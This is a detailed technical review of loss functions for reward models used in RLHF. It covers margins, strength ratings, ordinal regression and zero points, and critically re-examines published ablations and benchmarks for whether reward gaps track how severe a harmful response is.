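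The advantage applies more to the direction of a preference than to its strength. A strength rating is itself a number on a scale, and the raw kappa of 0.489 reflects disagreement about both direction and strength. Strength ratings do track differences in quality. In HelpSteer2-Preference, their correlation with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores was 0.90. But the same annotators had scored both responses just before comparing them, so some of the correlation may come from a wish to be consistent.

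In Meta's evaluations of Llama 2, annotators agreed more when rating single responses than when comparing responses. On Gwet's AC2, where 1 means perfect agreement, helpfulness comparisons scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while safety ratings of single responses scored between 0.70 and 0.95. The safety ratings used a five-point scale with separate levels for "mild or moderate" and "severe" violations. The two tasks differed in subject as well as format, and safety may be easier to agree on. Agreement on safety was also highest for models that rarely broke the rules, where annotators mostly found no violations. It was lower for models that often broke them, where annotators had to judge severity more often.

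Goldberger and Rudi recommend using cheap ratings to separate good items from bad and comparisons to order the best ones. They note that ratings, unlike comparisons, contain information about the average quality of the items. Deciding whether even the best response is safe to release requires that information, though choosing the best few items does not.

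## Ablation experiments: effects of strength ratings on ranking accuracy

In ablation experiments, several teams have trained reward models with different losses on the same data and compared their ranking accuracy. In the experiments below, strength ratings raised overall accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Most published reward models still use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

### Llama 2's two margin schedules

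Touvron and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, one with no margin term, one with the large margins described earlier (from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0), and one with margins a third as large (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0). The table shows their accuracy on Meta's held-out helpfulness pairs.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
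|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both schedules improved accuracy most on the top category, which Touvron and colleagues consider the most important for improving the language model. Tripling the margins raised accuracy there by only 0.3 points more and lowered it by 0.7 points on the weakest pairs. Those pairs have a margin of 0 in all three versions, so their loss function was the same throughout. The drop is either noise or a side effect of the other pairs' influence on the shared weights.

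The overall gains of 0.5 and 0.4 points are small enough for noise to matter. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches. If the helpfulness test set contained about 14,000 pairs, each overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. The comparison between versions is somewhat more precise because all three ranked the same pairs, but repeating the training could also change the results. The ablation did not cover the safety reward model.

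### Two clusters of scores

Touvron and colleagues also plotted the scores that each version gave to the test responses. Margins pushed the scores toward the extremes and into two clusters, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. The paper warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change and recommends further work on calibrating the scores.

Part of the split may come from how Meta displays the scores. Elsewhere in the paper, Meta reports scores after applying a sigmoid, which squeezes high scores together near 1 and low scores near 0. If the plotted scores also went through a sigmoid, one broad hump of raw scores could look like two clusters. For normally distributed raw scores centred on zero, two peaks appear once the standard deviation exceeds √2 ≈ 1.4. Margins of up to 3 could easily widen the spread that far.

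If the raw scores split, the effect on severity depends on which responses fall into each cluster. Suppose the household-repair responses score 4 for A, 3.5 for B, −3.5 for C and −4 for D, instead of 6, 5, 3 and 1. The gap between A and the lethal response, D, grows from 5 to 8, but the gap between A and C, which would only scratch a surface, grows from 3 to 7.5. Reinforcement learning would then discourage the scratch almost as strongly as the death.

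Even the larger penalty for D may disappear before reinforcement learning begins. Meta reversed the sigmoid and then whitened the scores, rescaling them to a standard mean and spread. Whitening just these four scores would shrink the gap between A and D from 8 to 2.1, while whitening the original scores would leave a gap of 2.6.

Two clusters of scores could be more useful for deciding whether to release a response, because few scores would lie near the boundary. However, the lower cluster would have to contain the unacceptable responses, and the margin loss does not ensure this. The loss also lowers the score of a harmless response if annotators rated it far worse than an excellent one. Llama 2's absolute scores did carry some information, since Touvron and colleagues found that average scores agreed well with annotators' seven-point quality ratings of individual responses. But those ratings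 measured general quality, so the agreement does not show how the most dangerous responses scored.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin term because the improvements diminished as the data grew, but it gives no figures. The improvements may have diminished because a larger dataset contains enough ordinary comparisons for the network to learn which kinds of response consistently lose, so the ratings add little to the ranking.

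Meta still collected strength ratings for Llama 3, but used them to select training data. It kept pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded those rated "slightly better" or "marginally better". This filtering has the same effect as the scaled Bradley–Terry loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Margins would also vary less across the remaining pairs, which would have margins of 3 or 2 under Llama 2's large schedule, instead of 0 to 3.

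The size of the gaps between scores also mattered little for Llama 3. Meta used the reward model to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 responses and to identify training examples whose scores fell in the top quarter. Both uses depend only on the order of the scores. Meta then trained the language model with DPO instead of reinforcement learning on the scores. Its decision to drop the margin is therefore weak evidence about cases where the size of the gaps matters.

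### Plain, margin and scaled losses on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues compared three losses on the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference. They started from both Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a version of it that they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark with 2,985 test pairs in four categories. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

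| Starting model | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Margin term | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness model | Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
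| Helpfulness model | Margin term | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness model | Scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss beat the ordinary loss by 1.2 points from the first starting point and by 1.0 from the second. The margin term made no difference in the first case and added 0.3 points in the second. Only the scaled loss raised the helpfulness model above 93.0, its score before any training on preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss probably makes the best use of the strength ratings.

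The agreement between the two starting points supports this conclusion, but the selection procedure weakens it. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, evaluated several checkpoints on RewardBench, and reported the one with the highest score. Choosing checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmark inflates the reported scores, and luck in that choice could account for part of a one-point lead. Sampling error alone is about half a point for a single overall score.

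Changes to the data had effects of similar size. Wang and colleagues repeated the best scaled run without the 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. When they kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, the score fell to 92.7. When they also used every annotator's rating, instead of only the three most similar, it fell to 92.3.

The margin term's best result was on safety, where it beat the ordinary loss by 4.1 points from the first starting point but by only 0.3 points from the second. The ordinary loss had a higher learning rate in the first comparison, which may explain some of the larger lead. The safety result is not evidence that the model learned severity, because the training data contained no unsafe content and the safety category tests whether the model prefers a refusal to an answer that complies with an unsafe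 request. A model can pass that test without distinguishing mild harm from severe harm.

Wang and colleagues then used DPO versions of the three losses to train language models directly. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of almost ±3 points. Any benefit of the ratings was too small for this test to detect.

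### Margins without human ratings

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to sort preference pairs from HH, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, into four levels of strength. Adding margins based on these levels raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set, and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled.

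This experiment supports only a narrow conclusion. The reward model was weak compared with others in the same paper, which reached about 72% accuracy on HH. The margins also gave it GPT-4's judgments about which preferences were clear, and human ratings might not have helped as much.

Qin and colleagues also propose a margin that needs no ratings. If a pair's gap is below the average for its training batch, the algorithm subtracts that average as a margin. This pushes the model to widen its smallest gaps, including those between responses that really are similar. Since the margin comes from the reward model's own scores, it adds no information about how strong a preference is.

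*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates margins from estimates of preference strength. Adding them to all the data improved the reward model. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, margins alone brought only minor gains, which the paper attributes to the differences already being large. A pair such as A and D would probably fall into that 10% if the estimates reflected the danger.

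### The Skywork comparison of eight losses

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained Google's Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 pairs with each of eight losses, none of which used strength ratings. Any margin m was the same for every pair, so the experiment tested whether reshaping the loss or widening all the reward gaps improves accuracy. The table gives RewardBench scores.

| Loss | Difference from the ordinary loss | Overall | Chat | Safety |
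|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | None | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | Divides every gap by a constant | 93.7 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Focal | Gives less weight to pairs the model already orders well | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| Focal with penalty | Also discourages near-ties | 93.4 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Hinge | Stops widening a gap once it reaches m | 93.3 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Tempered log | Replaces the logarithm with a power of the probability | 92.9 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
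| Margin mean squared error | Pulls every gap toward m | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Classifies each response separately as preferred or rejected | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.0 |

The ordinary loss had the highest overall score, but five others came within 0.9 points of it. The temperature variant divides every gap by a constant, which adds no information because the network can undo it by multiplying its scores by the same constant. Yet this change lowered the chat score by 1.5 points and raised the safety score by 0.7, so differences of that size between the other losses could also come from details of the optimisation.

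Better data raised the score more than any of these losses did. Liu and colleagues later filtered their dataset to 66,000 pairs and reached 96.3 with the same base model. They caution that the higher score may reflect overfitting to the benchmark.

The cross-entropy loss is the only one of the eight that is not shift-invariant:

L = −log σ(r⁺) − log(1 − σ(r⁻))

Here r⁺ is the preferred response's score and r⁻ is the other's. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give a loss of 0.95, while scores of 6 and 5 give a loss of 5.01, even though both pairs differ by 1. A score of zero therefore means that the model assigns equal probability to the response being a winner or a loser.

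The cross-entropy loss had the lowest overall score and the highest safety score. This is probably because a refusal always beats a compliant answer to a harmful request in the safety data, so the labels also describe each response by itself. In ordinary chat data, a good response can lose to a better one, and cross-entropy then gives it the same label as a dangerous response. The loss's zero point separates typical winners from typical losers, which is not the same as separating acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

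### What ranking accuracy misses

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two rewards, so these experiments can't show whether a reward model has learned how severe a flaw is. A model trained with margin mean squared error scored 92.3 on RewardBench, even though that loss sets the same target gap for every pair, whether the rejected response has a spelling mistake or could kill the user.

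A reward model can also improve without ranking more pairs correctly. In the earlier example of a change in style with a 1% chance of D, the break-even gap between A and D was 10 points. Widening the gap from 5 to 20 would make training discourage the change instead of encouraging it, without altering the order of any pair. Margins could thus have increased the penalty for severe failures in Llama 2 or HelpSteer2-Preference even where accuracy barely changed.

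Rare dangerous responses also have little effect on average accuracy. If one test pair in 1,000 contained a lethal response, misordering every such pair would lower a model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A benchmark the size of RewardBench would have about three such pairs.

### Losses in current use

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss remains the standard in reports from 2025 and 2026. Nvidia introduced the scaled loss, but its later report on reasoning models, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), describes a reward model trained with the ordinary loss. That model started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a single pass through the data worked best. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the benchmark above, reports training 120 Bradley–Terry reward models and leaves newer training methods to future work.

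The same loss is used in very different applications. *Omni-Reward* (2025) adopts it as "standard practice" for judging text, images, video and audio, although it also tests a model that generates its judgment as text. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses it for models with only 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. In general descriptions of the field, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the canonical implementation, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes the loss in the standard recipe.

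Margins remain an option and a research topic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a minimum gap as a possible remedy for the weaknesses of Bradley–Terry models. If that minimum is the same for every pair, it contains no information about strength. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) proposes a margin that adapts during training, on the grounds that a reward model should capture the distance between two responses as well as their order. Other recent proposals use ordinal regression or comparisons between preferences.

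No loss based on strength ratings has become standard in published work, though companies that keep their methods private may use one. The small gains in accuracy are one obstacle, and combining labels from different sources is another. Skywork's pairs come from seven datasets, with labels from human annotators, GPT-4 and another reward model. A developer who wanted rating-based margins for such a mixture would first have to put the labels on one scale.

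## Measurement experiments: whether reward gaps follow rated strength

Two studies test whether stronger preferences lead to wider reward gaps, something ranking accuracy cannot show. Chittepu and colleagues correlate the gaps with differences in quality scores, and Afsharrad and colleagues use the gaps to predict annotators' strength ratings. In both studies, the gaps are only loosely related to preference strength.

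### How DPO gaps compare with score differences

Chittepu and colleagues trained language models with DPO, which has no separate reward model, so they measured DPO's implicit reward. This is β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 2 means that training multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the other by e²⁰, or about 500 million.

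The experiments used UltraFeedback, in which several language models had scored the responses, and took the difference between two responses' scores as the true strength of the preference. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B was trained on about 60,000 preferences in six ways, with six random seeds each, and the reward gaps were compared with the score differences on held-out pairs.

Two of the six versions, ordinary DPO and DPO with a margin of 1 for every pair, used no information about strength. Two used the score differences directly, one as a margin term and the other as a weight on the loss. The last two used judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues derived these judgments from the same score differences. For one version they chose the two preferences at random, and for the other, called balanced here, they chose them so that every preference appeared equally often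 as the stronger one.

| Training | Pearson | Spearman | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.294 | 0.300 | 71.2% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.293 | 0.298 | 71.2% |
| Score difference as margin | 0.343 | 0.345 | 71.9% |
| Score difference as weight | 0.338 | 0.345 | 72.1% |
| Strength judgments, random | 0.364 | 0.369 | 71.1% |
| Strength judgments, balanced | 0.245 | 0.366 | 80.0% |

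Pearson's correlation measures how closely the gaps and score differences fit a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their rankings agree. Both equal 1 for a perfect match.

Ordinary DPO reached a Pearson correlation of 0.294 between score differences and reward gaps without any strength labels, probably because much better responses also win more consistently in similar pairs. The fixed margin made no difference. True margins raised the correlation to 0.343, and margins inferred from random judgments raised it to 0.364. The uncertainty in each figure is at most 0.004, so random seeds do not explain the improvement, but it is small. Score differences account for about 9% of the variation in gaps under ordinary DPO, 12% with true margins and 13% with inferred ones.

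Some of the remaining variation may have little to do with reward learning. The language models' scores contain errors. The implicit reward also sums a log-ratio over every token, so two long responses can have a wide gap for reasons unrelated to quality. A separately trained reward model might show a higher correlation.

Inferred margins may have done better than the true margins they came from partly because of their unit. A score difference of 5, used as a margin, sets a target gap of about 5, which at β = 0.1 means changing the odds by a factor of e⁵⁰. An inferred margin is another pair's current gap, so it always has the right unit. The judgments also formed 120,000 training examples, twice as many as the other versions had. When Chittepu and colleagues gave the other versions a second pass through their data, ranking accuracy fell in every case, for example from 71.2% to 68.4% for ordinary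 DPO. They did not report correlations for those runs, so the extra training could still explain part of the lead.

The larger Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, with Pearson correlations of 0.315 for ordinary DPO, 0.379 with true margins and 0.396 with random judgments.

Even a high correlation would not show that the widest gaps are wide enough. Gaps of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.9 for score differences of 1, 2 and 9 have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, although the last gap is only 16% wider than the first. Reinforcement learning would penalise the worst response barely more than a slightly worse one.

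### Results with less data

Chittepu and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments. One used GPT-4.1-mini's judgments on 5,000 preferences, and the other used 7,500 preferences with judgments again derived from the scores. The table gives the Pearson correlations with UltraFeedback's score differences.

| Training | 5,000 preferences | 7,500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.117 | 0.145 |
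| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.104 | 0.137 |
| Score difference as margin | 0.105 | 0.186 |
| Score difference as weight | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| Strength judgments, random | 0.141 | 0.240 |

All these correlations are much lower than on the full dataset. With 5,000 preferences, weights helped but true margins did not, and with 7,500 the result was reversed. Nothing in the two losses would explain this reversal, so the ranking of the methods is probably unstable at these dataset sizes. The figures for 7,500 preferences also have no uncertainty estimates.

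Training on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments raised the correlation by only 0.024 over ordinary DPO. This may understate what the model learned from them. If GPT-4.1-mini and UltraFeedback's judges disagree about which preferences are strong, a model that follows GPT-4.1-mini perfectly will still correlate poorly with UltraFeedback's judges.

### Accuracy and the quality of generated answers

Balanced judgments raised ranking accuracy from 71% to 80% but gave the lowest Pearson correlation. The model ordered more of the weak preferences correctly and fewer of the strong ones. This is a bad tradeoff for preventing severe failures if the dangerous responses appear in the strongly rated pairs.

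The higher accuracy did not depend on accurate strength judgments either. Chittepu and colleagues added errors to the judgments, more often when two preferences were close in strength. If strength is the UltraFeedback score difference, which cannot exceed 9, even the most unequal preferences get the right label only 64% of the time in the noisiest setting. Yet accuracy with balanced judgments rose from 80.6% in the least noisy setting to 84.3% in the noisiest. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the errors keep the model from fitting weak preferences too closely.

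They then compared the answers that the trained language models wrote. The judge was UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts. Against ordinary DPO, the win rates were:

- 62.4% with random judgments
- 61.3% with true margins
- 57.8% with balanced judgments
- 54.9% with a fixed margin
- 53.7% with weights

Random judgments also did best on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answers to general instructions. Their length-corrected win rate was 14.2%, compared with 12.4% for true margins, 12.3% for balanced judgments and 11.7% for ordinary DPO.

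The version with the highest accuracy was therefore not the one that wrote the best answers. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to weak, noisy preferences, and support the explanation with a bound on ranking errors for new data. For a linear reward function, one term of the bound grows with

√( Σ 1/mᵢ² )

where mᵢ is the margin of pair i. A pair with a margin of 0.5 adds 4 to the sum, while a pair with a margin of 5 adds 0.04. Balanced sampling includes more weak preferences, so its bound is looser. They present the bound as intuition, since real reward models are not linear.

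The correlation between gaps and score differences does not reliably predict answer quality either. On the full dataset, margins and weights had nearly the same correlation, but their win rates were 61.3% and 53.7%. In the 7,500-preference experiment, increasing the number of random judgments per preference from two to eight lowered the correlation from 0.240 to 0.232 but raised the win rate from 71% to 77%.

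### Benchmark results for ordinal regression

Afsharrad and colleagues trained ordinary reward models with human strength ratings. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, for six settings in total. In each setting they compared three older methods with the all-threshold loss and two versions of ordinal regression, one with symmetric thresholds and one that learns thresholds separately for each direction.

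They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and on style. The table shows the average results over the six settings and how often each loss came first.

| Loss | RewardBench average | Times first | RM-Bench average | Times first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin term | 75.4 | 0 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 76.8 | 2 | 62.0 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 1 | 59.9 | 0 |
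| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 3 | 63.8 | 4 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 0 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3 | 0 | 60.7 | 1 |

The symmetric loss came first in 7 of 12 comparisons and had the highest average on both benchmarks. But it tied for last on RewardBench with Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2. The other two ordinal losses did no better overall than the older methods, so learning the thresholds is not enough to produce the symmetric loss's advantage.

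All these models used one random seed, and another experiment suggests that chance could account for differences of several points. Afsharrad and colleagues retrained the symmetric Llama model on HelpSteer2 after randomly moving some of the ratings up or down one level. Its RewardBench average was 84.3 with the original ratings, 80.8 with 75% of them moved and 84.6 with all of them moved. More corruption should not improve the model, so the rise from 80.8 to 84.6 probably reflects variation between runs.

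Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the small effect of these shifts as robustness to annotators who use the scale differently. The small effect also shows that benchmark accuracy depends little on the exact rating. The shifts change "slightly better" into a tie or "better" but never reverse which response was preferred.

The main results compare ways of using strength ratings but leave out the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the ratings. They therefore do not show whether any of these methods is better than that baseline.

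### Predicting the annotator's rating

The learned thresholds also convert a reward gap into a predicted rating. Afsharrad and colleagues tested these predictions on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. The older methods have no thresholds, so for these the researchers froze each trained reward model and fitted thresholds to its reward gaps on the training pairs.

| Loss | Exact rating | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
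|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Margin term | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |

The symmetric ordinal loss predicted the exact rating nearly twice as often as the margin loss, a difference far too large to be sampling error. But the margin loss is a weak baseline. If these pairs have the same mix of ratings as HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole, a rule that always predicts a tie would be exactly right 22% of the time, within one level 55% of the time, and wrong by 1.4 levels on average. That rule would beat all three older methods on all three measures. The ordinal loss would still beat the rule on exact ratings, by 8 percentage points, compared with its 14-point lead over the margin loss.

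The fitted thresholds may have failed because they came from the training pairs. After five passes through the data, a reward model usually separates those pairs more widely than new ones, so thresholds that suit the training gaps can be wrong for held-out gaps. Exact predictions fell from 29.2% on training pairs to 16.1% on held-out pairs with the margin loss, and from 60.2% to 29.7% with the ordinal loss. Fitting the thresholds on a separate set of pairs would have been a fairer test.

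Afsharrad and colleagues also report about 55% exact predictions and 85% within one level on HelpSteer3 validation pairs. These figures do not contradict the 29.7% for HelpSteer2, because the datasets differ. HelpSteer3 has several times as many training pairs, and in most of its subsets the ratings cluster around "better" in each direction, which makes the exact rating easier to predict once the model has identified the preferred response. Only the HelpSteer2 experiment compares the ordinal loss with other methods.

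This test also omits the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so it does not show how well gaps learned from choices alone would predict the ratings.

### The claimed reduction in the size of errors

Afsharrad and colleagues compare the symmetric ordinal loss with the ordinary loss by analyzing mistakes on RewardBench. Both reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B and used HelpSteer2. The ordinary model misordered 433 pairs and the ordinal model 282, a reduction of 35%. In the misordered pairs, the wrong response outscored the right one by an average of 3.83 for the ordinary model and 0.50 for the ordinal model. They describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, meaning the size of the scoring mistake, not the harm a response could do.

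Rescaling the scores changes the average size of the errors but not their number. Afsharrad and colleagues explain in an appendix that the ordinal model's penalty on its thresholds also limits its scores. The ordinary loss has no such penalty. Dividing the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error from 3.83 to 0.50 without correcting any errors.

The largest errors suggest that a difference in scale explains most of the reduction. They reach about 20 for the ordinary model and about 2.5 for the ordinal one, and dividing the ordinary model's largest error by 7.6 gives 2.6. In both models, the largest error is about five times the average, so the ordinal model does not have noticeably fewer extreme errors relative to its scale.

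A better comparison would divide each model's average error by the typical size of its correct gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues do not report that size for the ordinary model. If correct gaps averaged 15 for the ordinary model and 2 for the ordinal one, the average error would be about a quarter of the average correct gap for both.

The ordinary model's large errors still matter if a developer uses its scores to calculate probabilities. An error of 20 means the model gave the correct choice a probability of about 1 in 500 million. But a developer could reduce this overconfidence without strength ratings by dividing all the reward gaps by a constant fitted to held-out pairs.

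Smaller errors do not necessarily make reinforcement learning safer. Dividing the scores by 7.6 changes the optimal language model in the same way as multiplying the drift penalty β by 7.6, and it shrinks correct penalties along with incorrect ones.

This objection does not affect the drop from 433 to 282 errors, though the drop comes from one comparison of two models. The ordinal model's 282 errors would mean 90.6% accuracy on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, but its average in the main results is 84.3%, and only its chat score there is above 90%. The error analysis may have used a different checkpoint.

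### Rewards as probability distributions

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a reward model that predicts a rating for each response instead of a rating for the difference between two responses. The model assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model gives to the digits. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating:

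P = Σ p⁺(s) × P(s⁻ < s)

Here p⁺(s) is the probability that the preferred response gets rating s, and s⁻ is the other response's rating. Suppose the preferred response has a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 5, while the other has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 6. An 8 always wins and a 5 wins 60% of the time, so P = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 and the loss is 0.128. The score used afterwards is the average rating, 7.1 for the first response and 4.8 for the second.

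This loss contains no more information about strength than the Bradley–Terry loss does. If the model assigns probability 1 to a rating of 9 for one response and 8 for the other, P equals 1 and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if the ratings are 9 and 1.

A second version adds a label of good, normal or bad to each response. Training then moves probability toward ratings 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones.

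The experiment most relevant to strength compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, using about 31,000 role-playing examples with these quality labels. The test set had 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The table shows results after training on an equal mix of the role-playing data and general preference data.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Top response is good | Top response is not bad | Bottom response is bad |
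|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 86.0% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% | 87.2% |
| Ordinal probabilistic | 74.4% | 54.1% | 56.1% | 87.8% |
| Ordinal probabilistic with quality labels | 75.8% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 89.9% |

The margin improved on ordinary Bradley–Terry on every measure and gave higher ranking accuracy than the ordinal probabilistic model without quality labels, though those two models differ by only 0.2 points when averaged over the four measures. The quality labels added another 2.1 points. The best model still ranked a bad response first for about 41% of the questions, but about 69% of all the responses were bad, so some questions may have had few good alternatives.

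A margin can help without containing information about rated strength. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes a margin for role-playing from how well the reward model predicts the text of each response. The margin grows when the preferred text is easier to predict than the rejected text. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in ranking preferences. For repair advice, such a margin could be small or negative when the lethal response is fluent and conventional.

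*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also examines the scores of 100 excellent and 100 poor responses selected by experts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained without quality labels generally scored the excellent responses above 5 and the poor ones below 5. With the labels, most excellent responses scored between 7 and 9 and poor ones between 1 and 3. The labels also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average mismatch over the three quality levels was 26.7% for the starting model, 10.6% after ordinal training and 5.2% with quality labels.

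These results concern the level of the scores more than the size of the gaps, and their lowest quality label is "bad". A useless response and a lethal one can both belong in the range from 1 to 3, which limits the gap between them to 2 points, and the labels do not determine which should score lower.

### From rated quality to severity of harm

These experiments measure strength as the difference in rated quality between responses, using language models' scores in UltraFeedback or human ratings in the HelpSteer datasets. None compares reward gaps with labels for how severe a harm would be, so they do not establish that a reward model gives catastrophic responses wider gaps.

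Safety benchmarks do not fill this gap. RewardBench's safety score measures accuracy, so it counts a minor harm the same as a lethal one. Random strength judgments raised the safety score of Chittepu and colleagues' 3B model from 71.5 to 81.9, its largest gain in any category. With GPT-4.1-mini's judgments on 5,000 preferences, the safety score fell from 64.1 to 62.5.

A direct test could use the severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. A researcher would pair each harmful answer with a refusal of the same request and compare the average reward gaps for minor, moderate and severe harm. The pairs would have to be equally easy to judge, because severe harms might otherwise have wider gaps just because they are more obvious. If 99% of annotators preferred the refusal at every level of harm and the gap still widened with severity, the model would have learned something beyond how certain the choice was.

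## Training reports and experiments that add a zero point

Comparisons don't determine the level of the scores, so a developer who wants a zero point has to add other information. OpenAI's early reward models set the average score of human-written answers to zero. Later projects added labels for individual responses, which make zero the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

### Average human answers as zero

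*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. After training the reward model, the researchers shifted its scores so that the summaries written by the posts' authors averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports the same step with answers written by OpenAI's contractors and gives shift invariance as the reason.

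Both projects subtracted a single constant from every score. This fixes the average over all prompts but leaves the level for each prompt as arbitrary as before. If the contractors' answers averaged 5 before the shift, the household-repair scores of 6, 5, 3 and 1 would become 1, 0, −2 and −4. The four lethal responses in the earlier table would get the same scores under model 1, so one of them would score above the average human answer.

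Even on a typical prompt, this zero marks average quality, which may be far above or below what is acceptable. For the Reddit summaries, that average was not a high standard. Annotators preferred summaries from a small model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They gave the top overall rating to 45% of a larger model's summaries and only 23% of the human-written ones.

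When the researchers optimised language models very strongly against an earlier version of the reward model, that version eventually tended to give higher scores to the summaries annotators liked less.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labels that could have made a reward of zero more meaningful. Annotators rated the overall quality of single responses from 1 to 7 and marked whether each one gave harmful advice. OpenAI used these labels to evaluate its language models, but the reward model's loss used only rankings.

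Some developers pull scores toward zero during training instead of shifting them afterwards. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) adds a penalty for this purpose because the range of scores fluctuated a lot during training. If the penalty is the sum of the two squared scores in a pair, it splits into two parts:

(r⁺)² + (r⁻)² = ½(r⁺ + r⁻)² + ½Δ²

The first part works like the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use to align several reward models, so its zero does not mark the threshold of acceptability either. The second part narrows the reward gap.

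### Llama 2's safety threshold

Meta relied on the absolute level of its reward scores when it trained Llama 2. It passed the raw outputs of its helpfulness and safety reward models through a sigmoid, which produced scores between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, a response received its safety score as its reward if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers, or if that score was below 0.15. All other responses received their helpfulness scores.

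A sigmoid score of 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.7. Adding 2 to every raw safety score would leave the pairwise loss unchanged but move many responses across the 0.15 threshold.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe (precision), and 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it (recall). On untagged prompts, the other 45% would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone.

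The precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are. In Meta's safety data, about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same share, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe responses. If only 1% of responses were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%. The real figure might be higher, since safe answers to ordinary questions are probably easier to recognise than safe answers to provocative ones.

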